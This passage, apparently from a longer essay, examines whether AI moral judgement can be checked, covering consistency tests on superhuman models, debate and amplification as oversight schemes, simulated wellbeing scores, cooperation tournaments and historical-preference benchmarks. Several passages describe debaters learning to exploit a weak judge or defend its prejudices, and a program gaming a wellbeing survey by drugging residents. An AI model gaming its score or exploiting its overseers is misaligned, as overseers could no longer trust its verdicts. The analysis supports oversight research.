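The main objection to coherence as a test is that too many systems of judgements pass it. Take ten yes-or-no moral cases that form five pairs, where the two cases in each pair differ only in a detail that doesn't matter. Of the 1,024 possible sets of verdicts, 32 give both cases in each pair the same verdict. If each case has a right answer, only one of those 32 sets is entirely right, and another is equally coherent but wrong about all ten cases.

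A coherent moral system can be repugnant. A person could sincerely judge that killing at random is required and then adjust the rest of their beliefs to fit. Some defenders of coherence as a test reply that science has the same problem, since a researcher who refuses to give up creationism can follow scientific procedure and still end up with unreasonable views. But the creationist has to keep explaining away fossils and experimental results, while the believer in random killing faces nothing comparable except other people's horror.

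Two careful people can also reach different equilibria, and so can one person, depending on where she starts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an experiment by Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) in which the order and wording of cases affected professional philosophers' judgements, and neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. Rawls accepted that there may be no single equilibrium even for one person, and described the method as "a kind of psychology" that doesn't presuppose objective moral truths.

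### Finding errors without knowing the answer

Coherence is more useful for finding mistakes than for confirming that a judge is right. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) applies it to chess engines that play far better than anyone who could check their evaluations. The checks use relations between positions that even a beginner can see. If a player has only one legal move, the evaluation should be the same before and after it. If White and Black swap places on a mirrored board, the evaluation should stay the same for the player to move. If an engine gives different evaluations in either case, at least one of them is wrong.

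The team ran these checks on Leela, searching 400 positions per evaluation. Leela's evaluations run from −1 to +1, so a difference of 0.25 equals 12.5 percentage points in expected score. Its paired evaluations differed by more than 0.25 in 0.05 per cent of 400,000 positions with a forced move, 0.01 per cent of mirrored positions, and 0.6 per cent of 200,000 artificial positions that the team rotated or reflected.

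These failures were rare, but some were serious. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68 per cent chance of winning. After the move Leela recommended, its estimate fell to zero, because the move let White force checkmate. Searching eight times as many positions reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

Fluri and colleagues also tested language models on questions without a known answer. They asked GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, to decide whether 1,560 suspects should get bail, then changed the suspects' criminal records and asked again. In 78 cases, the model refused a suspect bail but granted it when the same suspect had a worse record.

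The simplest moral counterpart is to change only the names in a story. Suppose a model reads 1,000 stories in which somebody presents a colleague's idea as their own. It condemns 70 per cent of the culprits when they have foreign-sounding names and 50 per cent when the same stories use local ones. At least 200 stories therefore got different verdicts under the two sets of names, and one verdict in each of those pairs must be wrong. This is clear without knowing the right verdict on any story. A company could run the test cheaply on millions of stories.

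The test doesn't show whether the model is too harsh on foreigners or too lenient on locals. Training it to treat the names alike could settle the rate at 50 per cent, 70 per cent or anything else. The test also misses any prejudice that doesn't depend on names. A model of opinion in 1800 could score perfectly while approving of a husband beating his wife, whether his name is John or William.

A harder problem is deciding which changes shouldn't affect the judgement. In chess, the rules settle this. The team rotated only positions without pawns or castling rights, because pawns move in one direction and rotating the board changes which moves they can make. In ethics, people disagree about which features of a case are morally relevant. Most people now agree that a person's race shouldn't change the verdict, but many past defenders of slavery thought it should. A test that changes a dog to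 a child in a story about cruelty and expects the same verdict assumes one view of animals, and a model could fail it because its verdicts reflect another.

Passing one check is also weak evidence of coherence in general. When Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-4 to forecast events, the probabilities it gave for an event and its opposite were clearly inconsistent in 10.9 per cent of cases. A prompt that told it to consider both questions together cut this to 2.9 per cent, but its answers to different wordings of the same question then clearly conflicted more often, in 17.3 per cent of cases, up from 12.5. The team says that even models that pass simple checks don't deserve absolute trust.

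### When agreement is evidence

If several people work out the same sum separately and get the same answer, that answer is probably right. Agreement between moral judges can be evidence in the same way, but only if their mistakes are independent and each judge is more likely to be right than wrong.

Suppose ten judges independently conclude that a practice is wrong. Each is right about such questions 60 per cent of the time, and the practice was initially as likely to be wrong as not. Each verdict multiplies the odds that it is wrong by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so ten verdicts raise them to about 58 to 1, a probability of 98 per cent. If all ten are repeating one teacher who is right 60 per cent of the time, the odds are 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60 per cent. If they learned the view from three teachers who worked separately, the probability is 77 per cent. The strength of the evidence depends on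 the number of independent sources, which can be much smaller than the number of people who agree.

Suppose ten independent judges agree on a yes-or-no question whose two answers seemed equally likely beforehand. If each judge is right only 40 per cent of the time, their shared answer is 98 per cent likely to be wrong. Majority voting can amplify error in the same way. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) cites jury theorems, mathematical results on when pooling opinions leads to better decisions, as a reason for optimism about groups. But to apply such a theorem to a moral question, people need to know that the judges are better than chance on it, and they don't have an independent way to find out.

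Independence is sometimes easier to judge. Agreement is stronger evidence when it comes from societies that had little contact, or from people whose interests the verdict harms. A slave owner who concludes that slavery is wrong probably did not do so out of self-interest. Agreement is also stronger evidence when people reach the same verdict from different premises. In his later work, Rawls hoped for an "overlapping consensus", in which followers of different religions and philosophies accept the same political principles, each for their own reasons.

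Even isolated societies share a common source in human evolution. Most people think that pushing a stranger off a footbridge to stop a trolley is worse than diverting the trolley with a switch, although both acts kill one person to save five. The philosopher Peter Singer thinks the difference comes from an emotional response that evolved when people could harm each other only at close range. If he's right, worldwide agreement about the footbridge case might add little evidence that the judgement is correct.

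Agreement can be excellent evidence even when it has a shared source, as when people agree about where a cliff edge is because evolution gave them similar eyes. Evolution tended to correct errors in sight because ancestors who misjudged such edges were more likely to die. It is much harder to say why ancestors with mistaken views about what they owed to strangers would have had fewer children.

Language models can easily produce a lot of agreement on a moral judgement, but that agreement is weak evidence that the judgement is right. A thousand copies of one model are closer to one independent judge than to a thousand, and different companies' models learn from much of the same text. Training models to agree would make this worse, because the easiest way for them to agree is to share a prejudice.

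*A pluralist perspective on AI Alignment* warns against hoping for universal moral agreement. It suggests that the people who train AI systems should use reflective equilibrium to make their own morality more coherent, then align the systems with it. This would avoid forcing a consensus, but it would produce several systems that each pass the coherence test and disagree with each other.

### Debate as a game with a human judge

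Debate comes closest to giving ethics a win signal, because every debate has a winner. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. Two AI agents receive a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so the agents can train by self-play, as AlphaZero does.

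In the paper's example, two debaters advise a judge on where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge didn't know either point beforehand and didn't need to. The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

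Go shows why debate might work. A novice can't tell whether AlphaZero's move is good, but two copies of AlphaZero can play on from that move until the game ends, and the novice can then count the score. Irving and colleagues describe AlphaZero as their debate model with the rules of Go in place of the human judge.

They also give an example from mathematics. Suppose Alice claims there are 169 prime numbers up to 1,000, when there are 168. The judge can't count them all, so he asks Alice to split the total. She says there are 95 up to 500 and 74 above it. Since her two counts must add up to 169, at least one of them must be wrong. Bob knows there are only 73 in the upper half, so he picks that half and asks her to split it again. After at most ten splits, they are arguing about whether one number is prime, which the judge can check himself. For primes up to a trillion, it would take 40 splits.

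In theory, debate lets a limited judge settle very hard questions. Irving's team compares debates with classes of problems in computer science. A judge who can do only quick calculations can solve problems that have a quick method. If an expert gives him answers to check, he can also solve problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to verify. With two perfect debaters, he can settle any question that a computer could answer with a modest amount of memory, however long it took, such as perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of moves. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) proves that for questions where a suitable protocol exists, the debater arguing for the correct answer can expect to do better, even with limited computation.

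The prime example works because a false total must contain a false part, and the judge can check the last part without relying on opinion. Moral questions may lack both properties. In the argument about keeping pets, the debaters might agree on all the facts but disagree about how to weigh them, and splitting that disagreement into smaller parts doesn't make it a factual one. Irving's team acknowledges part of this problem, saying it isn't clear that debate gives the right outcome when considerations combine in a more complicated way than addition.

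Debate can also teach debaters to defend the judge's prejudices. Suppose that when one debater defends a prejudice the judge holds and the other attacks it, the defender wins 70 per cent of the time. Defending the prejudice then raises a debater's chance of winning from 50 to 70 per cent against an opponent who attacks it, and from 30 to 50 per cent against one who defends it. Self-play would therefore teach both debaters to defend the prejudice, and the judge would stop hearing the case against it. If good arguments were strong enough for the attacker to win 55 per cent of the time, self-play would teach both to attack it instead.

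Debate could correct a prejudice that most judges would abandon after hearing the best case against it, but it would reinforce a prejudice that most of them still held. Irving's team asks whether people will "be convincible away from initially wrong moral sentiments", and suggests starting with questions where people's first answers are prone to bias.

### Experiments on debate

Irving's team ran only one formal experiment, with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that had learned to recognise digits from a few pixels. Two debaters saw the whole image, each named a digit, and they took turns revealing pixels. One debater always told the truth about the digit and the other always lied. The judge was right 59.4 per cent of the time with six random pixels, and 88.9 per cent with six pixels that the debaters had chosen. Accuracy with the debaters' pixels was only 74.4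 per cent when the liar did not have to stick to one false digit.

The debaters could choose pixels to mislead the judge but couldn't fake one, so the truthful debater always had real evidence to show. Later experiments with language models suggest that such evidence matters a lot. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) found that debate helped a judge answer questions about a passage that only the debaters could read. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that the advantage shrinks when the judge can see the passage too, so some of the gain came from debaters finding quotations for the judge.

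Elasky's team tested judges who had all the information. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or visual puzzle, another copy of it criticised the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the team also ran a version in which only the proposer argued. The score gave equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. Adding the critic raised it by 14.0, 14.0 and 15.7 points for three pairs of models, but hardly changed it for the other two (+1.4 and −0.2). Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

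Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. For example, a critic might give an input on which a program fails, and the judge could work through it. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only five pairs, and the team says that nobody has tested it on subjects where a program can't check the answer. A judge in a moral debate can check a factual claim, but has no similar way to check the claim that a dog's loneliness matters more than its owner's pleasure, and can only take the critic's word or rely on his own opinion.

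Experiments with people are closer to the moral case. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people for five experiments about little-known scientific and technological developments. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Other participants questioned a single adviser arguing for one of the statements. Their accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change too small to mean much.

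Guessing would have scored 50 per cent, so the people who read a debate finished only about 8 points above chance. They also started lower than the other group, which left them more room to improve. A single adviser is also a weak comparison. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that in earlier experiments where a single adviser had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, judges did worse with the adviser than with a debate. An adviser free to choose its own answer might do better.

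Still, the result is encouraging, since people changed their minds in the right direction about subjects they knew little about. When Carro and colleagues pooled the votes of several human judges, weighting some more than others, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Pooling didn't significantly help when language models were the judges, even with more of them. With debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0, though that drop may be due to chance. Human judges are too slow for millions of self-play debates, so a model would have to do most of the judging.

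When panels of similar judges discussed the question, a minority with the right answer gave in more often than a minority with the wrong one. The pattern reversed in more varied panels. This fits the argument about independent sources and suggests that letting similar judges talk until they agree can make their answers worse.

Researchers have also begun to train models to debate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports the result stated in its title. Carro's team describes a 2026 study in which training against a weaker judge improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. KataGo's attackers exploited its weaknesses in a similar way, but in a debate the opponent can point out the trick.

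In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), true claims were easier to argue for than false ones, but this advantage was smaller when language models did the arguing than when people did. The paper suggests that the advantage may shrink further as models become more persuasive. If a model can persuade people of a claim and also of its opposite, its success isn't evidence for either.

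In all of these experiments, the researchers knew the right answer, such as which digit was in the image, whether the program passed its tests or which statement about technology was true. Even *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), which had people judge disputed claims after a debate between two copies of GPT-4o, used factual claims, so the researchers could tell that debate had moved people towards the truth rather than just changed their minds.

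On a moral question, researchers could measure whether judges changed their minds, and whether they were still doing so when the debate ended, but not whether the change was an improvement. The debate experiments give some reason to expect that debate helps people notice bad arguments about ethics too, because many bad arguments contain factual errors or contradictions. They give much less reason to expect debate to correct a wrong sense of what matters.

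### Amplification and AlphaGo Zero

Another way to improve a judge is to give it more time and help. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) call their version iterated amplification in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. A person receives a question that is too hard to answer directly, splits it into easier questions, gives those to copies of a model and combines the answers. The model then learns to produce the combined answer in one step. The person can use the improved model to take on harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

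Paul Christiano's post *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017, republished 2019) compares his proposed training scheme with AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo Zero's network trains to match the results of its own search, and in Christiano's scheme a system trains to match the results of its own longer thinking. He hoped that if the system's values were close enough to right at the start, this could make it both smarter and better behaved, without anyone having to specify a reward.

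Amplification can be more accurate than a model's direct judgement. Suppose a model judges a complicated moral case correctly 70 per cent of the time. If the case splits into five simpler questions, and the model gets each right 95 per cent of the time, it gets all five right about 77 per cent of the time. If the answers are easy to combine, training on the results improves the model.

But somebody has to ask the right five questions. If nobody asks how a decision affects animals, no amount of recursion will add that consideration. AlphaGo Zero doesn't have this problem, because the rules list every legal move and the random noise in its search makes it try some that look bad. Nobody has a list of every moral consideration. Charlie Steiner, commenting on Christiano's post, pointed out a related difference, that somebody wins a simulated game of Go even if both players are terrible, while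 amplification has no such signal. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" and more likely to be stable.

Comparing ethics with Go can also hide the difference between a system's ability and whether it has the right aim. AlexMennen (2018), in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, observes that people often don't separate the two in Go because they measure a program's success on a single scale. In ethics, a system's ability can improve without its aim improving, because a system that thinks longer may simply get better at defending the values it started with.

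### Ideal observers and extrapolated wishes

Some theories avoid the weaknesses of actual judges by appealing to perfect ones. In 1952, the philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows every non-moral fact, can vividly imagine how everyone involved feels, has no personal interests or passions that would favour one side, and is consistent, but is otherwise a normal person. Firth left words like "fair" and "good" out of the description because a definition of rightness that used them would be circular.

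Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, made a related proposal in 2004, called coherent extrapolated volition, for what a very powerful AI should aim at. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. It would act only where those improved wishes agreed.

Both proposals give "superhuman ethics" a clear meaning, which is that a system's verdicts match the ideal observer's more often than people's do. Nobody can calculate the ideal observer's verdicts, just as nobody can calculate the true value of most chess positions. But finished games and endgame tablebases give some information about true values in chess, whereas there is no ideal observer to consult.

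A program could simulate an ideal observer, but the result would be a guess about what a perfect person would say, and people would have to judge that guess. Two ideal observers might also disagree, since two otherwise normal people with different temperaments might weigh the same facts differently. Yudkowsky's rule deals with this by having the AI act only on shared wishes, so it gives no answer to questions on which people would still disagree.

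Researchers could test a modest version by asking 1,000 people a moral question, giving them a month with the relevant facts and the best arguments on each side, and asking again. They could then train a model to predict the second answers from the first. The second answers would be a real answer key, and the model might well judge better than people do before they have thought about a question. This would still be imitation learning, though from more thoughtful people. The model would also learn to predict any prejudice that survived the month, and some might survive if reflection doesn't even stop philosophers' answers from depending on the order of the questions.

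## Consequences, cooperation and history as tests of moral judgement

Reflection can leave a prejudice in place, because people who reflect are still using their own moral judgement. Other evidence might come from what happens when somebody acts on a moral view, whether a society that holds it manages to cooperate, and what later generations think of it.

### A simulated town with a score

Suppose researchers build a simulated town of 1,000 residents and track each resident's wellbeing on a scale from 0 to 10. A program sets the town's rules, such as who pays tax and when officials may lie, and the simulation runs through fifty years in a few seconds. Two copies of the program each run a town, and the copy whose town scores higher wins. The program can train by self-play this way, and after millions of games it might run the town far better than any person could.

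Before the first game, somebody has to decide how to combine the wellbeing of 1,000 residents into one score. Suppose policy A gives every resident a wellbeing of 6, while policy B gives 900 residents 7 and the other 100 residents 1.

| Score | Policy A | Policy B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total wellbeing | 6,000 | 6,400 | B |
| Wellbeing of the worst-off resident | 6 | 1 | A |
| Average logarithm of wellbeing | 1.79 | 1.75 | A |
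| Total wellbeing of the 900 only | 5,400 | 6,300 | B |

(The logarithm makes a gain count for more when the person who gets it has less.)

A program scored on the total will learn to sacrifice the 100, and one scored on how the worst-off resident fares will learn to protect them. Philosophers have long argued about whether such a sacrifice is right, and more games won't help them settle it, because no game the program plays tests which score is right.

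The simulator contains moral assumptions too. If an undiscovered lie doesn't reduce anyone's wellbeing in the simulation, the program will learn that officials may lie whenever nobody will find out. Some people think such a lie wrongs the person who believes it, and the simulation can't test whether they are right. The program may also exploit the way wellbeing is measured. If the measure is residents' answers to a daily survey, the program could win every game by giving everybody a drug that makes them answer 10.

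People chose the rules of chess too, but two people who prefer different rules can play different games, and neither is mistaken about chess. People who disagree about policies A and B want to know which one is right, and choosing a score assumes the answer.

### Where people agree about harm

A wellbeing score may still be good enough where people already agree about what counts as harm. Suppose policy C gives 900 residents a wellbeing of 7 and the other 100 a wellbeing of 6. C scores higher than A on total wellbeing, on the logarithm and among the 900, and the same as A on the worst-off resident. None of these scores gives a reason to prefer A, so researchers could train a program on comparisons like this without settling the dispute about B.

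Road safety and the treatment of infectious disease come fairly close to this. People with very different moral views agree that fewer deaths from malaria are better, other things being equal, and researchers can count deaths. A system that learned from such counts could become better than any person at judging which of two programmes prevents more harm, which is a factual question that matters a great deal morally.

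Agreement of this kind covers few hard cases. If a policy affects ten groups, and each independently has an even chance of gaining or losing, all ten gain or all ten lose in only 2 cases out of 1,024. Real effects tend to be more correlated than that, but most disputed policies help some groups at the expense of others. Even in road safety, somebody has to decide how many minutes of extra travel are worth accepting to save one life.

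The table scores four possible tests of moral judgement on the six properties that make winning a good test in chess and Go. The four are measured wellbeing, experiments in living (trying out a moral view by living according to it), success at cooperating, and the opinion of later generations.

| Property | Measured wellbeing | Experiments in living | Success at cooperating | Later opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
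| Independent of the judgement in training | Yes, after somebody chooses the score | Partly | Yes, if the payoffs are fixed | Partly |
| Verdict on unfamiliar answers | Yes, in a simulation | Only after people try them | Yes, in a game | Only on questions later people considered |
| Cheap | In a simulation | No | In a game | For the past only |
| Undisputed | Only the measurement | No | Only who scored most | No |
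| Hard to pass without the skill | No | No | No | No |
| Same as the goal | Only if the score is right | Partly | No | No |

### Experiments in living

John Stuart Mill, a thoroughgoing empiricist (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *John Stuart Mill*), wanted to test moral views on real lives. He argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people should be free to try different ways of living, so that everybody can see how each turns out.

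Elizabeth Anderson's *John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living* (1991) explains how such experiments could test ideas of the good, using Mill's own life as its main example. His father brought him up on Jeremy Bentham's theory that pleasure is the only good and that only the amount of it matters. At 20, Mill realised that he wouldn't be happy even if all the reforms he was working for came about, and he fell into a depression. Bentham's theory didn't help him, but poetry did, and he came to believe that some pleasures are better in kind than others.

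On Anderson's account, a conception of the good passes the test if the person finds it compelling as a way of understanding herself, and if it explains her crisis and helps her out of it. Bentham's theory failed this test for Mill. The test is a real check in one respect, because the outcome went against what Mill had learned to believe.

Mill's life is a very noisy test of Bentham's theory. A follower of Bentham could blame Mill's depression on overwork or on his father, and nobody can rerun Mill's youth hundreds of times with a different theory to find out. Mill also had to use his own judgement to decide that poetry had made his life better, rather than just making him feel better for a while.

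Anderson also argues that a theory that defines the good only in empirical, non-evaluative terms undermines itself, because people who try to live by it lose the higher feelings that a flourishing life needs. She thinks people need ideas such as dignity and nobility to live well. Researchers have to define wellbeing without such ideas to measure it and use the score for training. If she is right, a score defined this way can't be a complete account of the good.

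Living a certain way also mainly tests whether that way of life is good for the person living it. A slave owner could find his way of life compelling and keep his beliefs through every crisis, but this would show little about what he owes the people he enslaves.

Experiments on whole communities include more of the people affected. *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living* (Schliesser, 2024) describes the philosopher Ryan Muldoon's version, in which groups with different values keep trying out ways of living together. What they learn may justify an arrangement or show why an existing one works. The paper's historical example is New Lanark, the Scottish mill village that the industrialist Robert Owen ran in the early nineteenth century. Owen housed his workers well, educated their children and delayed child labour. He claimed the results proved that his principles, including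 the greatest happiness of the greatest number, were valid for all times and people.

New Lanark was very profitable, and Owen's reports are some evidence that educating workers is profitable, but they are weak evidence for his moral principles. As Schliesser points out, Owen didn't publish his data, and he had the villagers taught his principles from an early age, so the subjects of the experiment learned to approve of the theory it was supposed to test. Schliesser also notes that New Lanark supports Bentham's side against Mill. Two experiments in living gave opposite results, and since they measured different things, we can't simply combine their results.

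### Social feedback

In 1986, the philosopher Peter Railton proposed a way for experience to correct moral views without anyone setting up an experiment. He began with what is good for one person. Lonnie, a traveller, feels ill and wants milk, but he is dehydrated and milk will make him worse. A fully informed version of Lonnie would want him to drink clear fluids. If Lonnie happens to drink some, he will feel better and may start to want them, so his wants can move towards his real interests even if he never learns he was dehydrated.

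Railton then applied this to societies. On his view, what is morally right is roughly what people would rationally approve if they counted everybody's interests equally and knew all the relevant facts. A society that ignores one group's interests builds up discontent in that group, which may lead to unrest. Over time, this pressures the society to take those interests into account.

Unrest is a better signal than opinion in one way, because it can happen even when the rulers are sure they are treating everybody fairly. But it depends on how much power the mistreated group has. If two groups suffer equally and only one can strike or rebel, the rulers get feedback only about that one. Animals and future generations can't rebel at all. The signal is also slow. Slavery in the territory that became the United States lasted about 246 years, from 1619 to 1865, although enslaved people resisted throughout.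 Railton claimed only that societies have a tendency to correct themselves, which other forces can outweigh.

Unrest also has a more basic problem as a verifier. It shows that a group is dissatisfied, but people can treat this as a sign of injustice only if they already accept that the group's interests count. Slave owners also resisted abolition, in the United States by going to war. Under Railton's definition their dissatisfaction counts for less, because counting everybody equally favours the enslaved. But then the moral judgement comes from the definition, and the unrest only provides information about people's interests.

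### Ethics as a tool for cooperation

The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in 2011 that ethics is a kind of social technology. He thinks it began tens of thousands of years ago, when people in small groups kept failing to respond to each other's needs and the resulting conflicts threatened the group. Shared rules reduced these failures. In his view, reducing them is the function of ethics, much as pumping blood is the function of a heart, and a moral code makes progress when it performs its function better.

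If Kitcher is right, people could check a moral code by looking at its effects. Anthropologists can count fights and failures to share food, whatever they think of the group's morality.

Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod measured cooperation even more exactly by inviting people to enter programs in a tournament of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

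The first tournament had 14 entries plus a program that moved at random, and each match lasted 200 rounds. Tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move, won. It averaged 504 points a match, compared with the 600 each side gets when both always cooperate. Axelrod published the results and ran a second tournament with 62 entries, and tit for tat won again.

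Tit for tat can't outscore its opponent in any match, since it never defects more often than the opponent does. Against a program that always defects, it loses by 199 points to 204. It won the tournaments because it got other programs to cooperate with it. This is encouraging, because a simple form of fairness did well in a game that doesn't score fairness.

As with KataGo, however, a good record against one set of opponents didn't guarantee success against others. Axelrod calculated that a more forgiving program, which defects only after its opponent defects twice in a row, would have won the first tournament. Somebody entered it in the second, and it came 24th.

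### A society that cooperates by oppressing outsiders

Suppose 100 players each play 200 rounds against every other player, using Axelrod's payoffs. Ninety are insiders. The other ten are outsiders, who always cooperate because the insiders have made them unable to retaliate. If everybody cooperates, each player gets 99 × 600 = 59,400 points. If the insiders cooperate with each other and defect against the outsiders, each insider gets 89 × 600 + 10 × 1,000 = 63,400. Each outsider gets only 5,400, all from games with other outsiders.

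The oppressors take the top 90 places in this tournament. The arrangement is stable, because an insider's score would drop to 59,400 if they started treating outsiders fairly. If the outsiders could play tit for tat, each insider would score only 55,440, and oppression would no longer be to their advantage. So oppression lowers the insiders' scores only when the victims can retaliate, and Railton's feedback has the same weakness.

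Something similar happened in a real competition in 2004, when a team from the University of Southampton entered a large group of programs in a tournament marking the twentieth anniversary of Axelrod's work. The programs recognised each other by their opening moves. Some then let their partners exploit them, and all defected against programs from other teams. The team took the top three places.

The oppression lowers the total score in the imaginary tournament from 5.94 million to 5.76 million points, so somebody could object to it on those grounds. But judging by the total instead of each player's own score is again a moral choice. The objection also depends on the payoffs. If a defector got 7 points for exploiting a cooperator instead of 5, the total would be higher with the oppression than without it.

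Kitcher's theory has a similar problem. A moral code that gets insiders to share food and settle quarrels while they enslave their neighbours seems to do what ethics originally did, since the original rules governed life inside small groups. Kitcher can make the attractive reply that slavery is a massive failure to respond to other people's needs, and that ethical progress includes extending protection to outsiders. But the insiders could answer that their code works well for the people it is meant to serve. To show that they are wrong, Kitcher has to say whose needs the code should serve, and counting fights cannot answer that question.

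Waldner describes how AI systems might evolve under competition. He distinguishes the set of actions that are good enough for a system to survive from the set that are ethically acceptable, and looks for ways to make the two overlap. He also warns that early cooperation between AI systems and people could be exploitative.

### Language models in games with moral rewards

Elif Akata and colleagues reported in 2025 that the language model GPT-4 was unforgiving in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. If its partner defected once, it defected from then on, whereas tit for tat returns to cooperating as soon as its partner does.

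Elizaveta Tennant and two colleagues in London trained a small language model on the game with moral rewards. One reward, representing a duty, penalised the model for defecting against a partner who had just cooperated. The other, representing utilitarianism, was the sum of both players' points. The model learned to follow these rewards, could unlearn a selfish strategy, and applied some of what it had learned to other simple games.

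The two rewards differ in how they treat a player who always defects. With Axelrod's payoffs, cooperating with such a player produces a total of 0 + 5 = 5 points a round, while defecting produces 1 + 1 = 2. The utilitarian reward therefore trains a model to let the defector exploit it indefinitely, while the duty doesn't apply, because the defector never cooperates. Training could make a model follow either principle almost perfectly, but the scores wouldn't show which principle is better.

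A proposal called *Moral-Absolute-Zero Reasoner (MAZR)* applies self-play to moral questions. Its design is based on the Absolute Zero Reasoner, a language model that sets itself programming problems, solves them and gets its reward by running the code. In the moral version, one model would invent dilemmas, answer them and train on the rewards. Because ethics has no equivalent of running the code, the proposal includes a substitute.

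The reward for an answer is h × s, where h is 0 if the answer breaks a fixed rule, such as a ban on advocating violence, and 1 otherwise. The score s, between 0 and 1, comes from a preference model, a second network trained to predict human moral verdicts. Its training data would include existing collections of such verdicts and a language model's judgements based on a written list of principles. The reward for inventing a dilemma is h × s* × l, where s* is the preference model's score for the inventor's own answer, and l is highest when the model gets dilemmas of that kind right about half the time.

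Suppose the preference model gives 0.8 to a popular verdict and 0.3 to an unpopular but correct one. Training will push the model towards the popular verdict. Under the second reward, a dilemma to which the inventor gives the unpopular answer can earn at most 0.3, so the model will also learn to stop asking questions on which it disagrees with the people in the data.

*Moral-Absolute-Zero Reasoner (MAZR)* plans a debate between two copies of the model when the preference model is unsure or the two answers differ. The same model could act as the judge, applying the written principles. This might well make the answers more consistent and better argued. But the paper inaccurately describes the loop as learning from scratch with verifiable rewards. The training remains tied to human moral judgement through the preference model, the rules and the principles.

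### Later opinion as an answer key

People often find out that a moral view was wrong, or at least believe they have. Most people in 1700 accepted practices that nearly everybody now condemns. If later generations tend to judge better, we could use their opinions to check those of earlier generations.

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, turned this idea into a set of tests. They worry that AI systems trained on today's preferences will reinforce today's moral mistakes, and they want systems that learn how moral views have changed. They collected 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022. For each of nine centuries, they took two sizes of Llama 3, a modern language model from Meta, and trained them further on that century's text to stand in for the people of the time. They compared the models by scoring their answers to moral questions on 19 scales, such as how much weight the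 answers give to fairness.

There are three tests. In PG-Follow, a system receives the preferences of successive centuries and has to keep up with them. In PG-Predict, it is scored on how closely its preferences match those of later centuries. In PG-Coevolve, simulated people also learn from the system's answers, and the test measures whether this moves them towards or away from the views that later centuries held.

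The PG-Predict formula gives extra weight to later centuries. For each century m, it takes the system's highest similarity to any century from m onwards, then adds up these values. For example, a system with similarities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 to three successive centuries scores 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.5 = 2.0. A system with the same similarities in reverse order scores 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 2.7, because its highest similarity is to the latest century.

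Qiu and colleagues compared systems that only follow the latest preferences with systems that extrapolate the trend. For example, if support for a practice fell from 90 to 60 per cent between two centuries, a straight line predicts 30 per cent in the next one. Extrapolation scored higher on PG-Predict with one standard training method (29.5 against 23.3 for the best version of each) and slightly lower with another (31.3 against 31.7). The team calls the results exploratory. It says that the historical models have limited ability to reflect real trends in values, and that the texts, nearly all of them in English, have little cultural diversity.

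PG-Predict rewards whatever came later, so using it means assuming that history went in the right direction, whichever direction that was. The team says that its approach makes no assumption about the direction of moral progress, but this is true only in the sense that nobody wrote down which views are better.

### Models that stop at a date

A version of Llama 3 adapted to represent the thirteenth century has already learned from modern text. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, in *History LLMs*, explain that a trained model can't forget what happened later, and that no prompt fully removes this hindsight. They avoid the problem by training Ranke-4B only on text from before a chosen date. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) likewise notes that models trained on Polish text from before 1918 have no later knowledge to suppress. According to *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025), even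 a small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914 reproduced the style of the period much better than a present-day one, though its text made less sense.

Keeping later text out of historical training data is difficult. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a model on 54 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from 1700 to 1913, after filtering out library stamps, web addresses and similar traces of later times. The model still picked up some information about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. The team traced the leak to a journal that began before 1913, whose later issues were included because the catalogue gave only the year of the first. When asked about later events, versions of the model showed some real knowledge in at most 0.6 per cent of answers. But the team points out that leaked social values are harder to detect than leaked facts, and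 leaked values matter most for a test of moral judgement.

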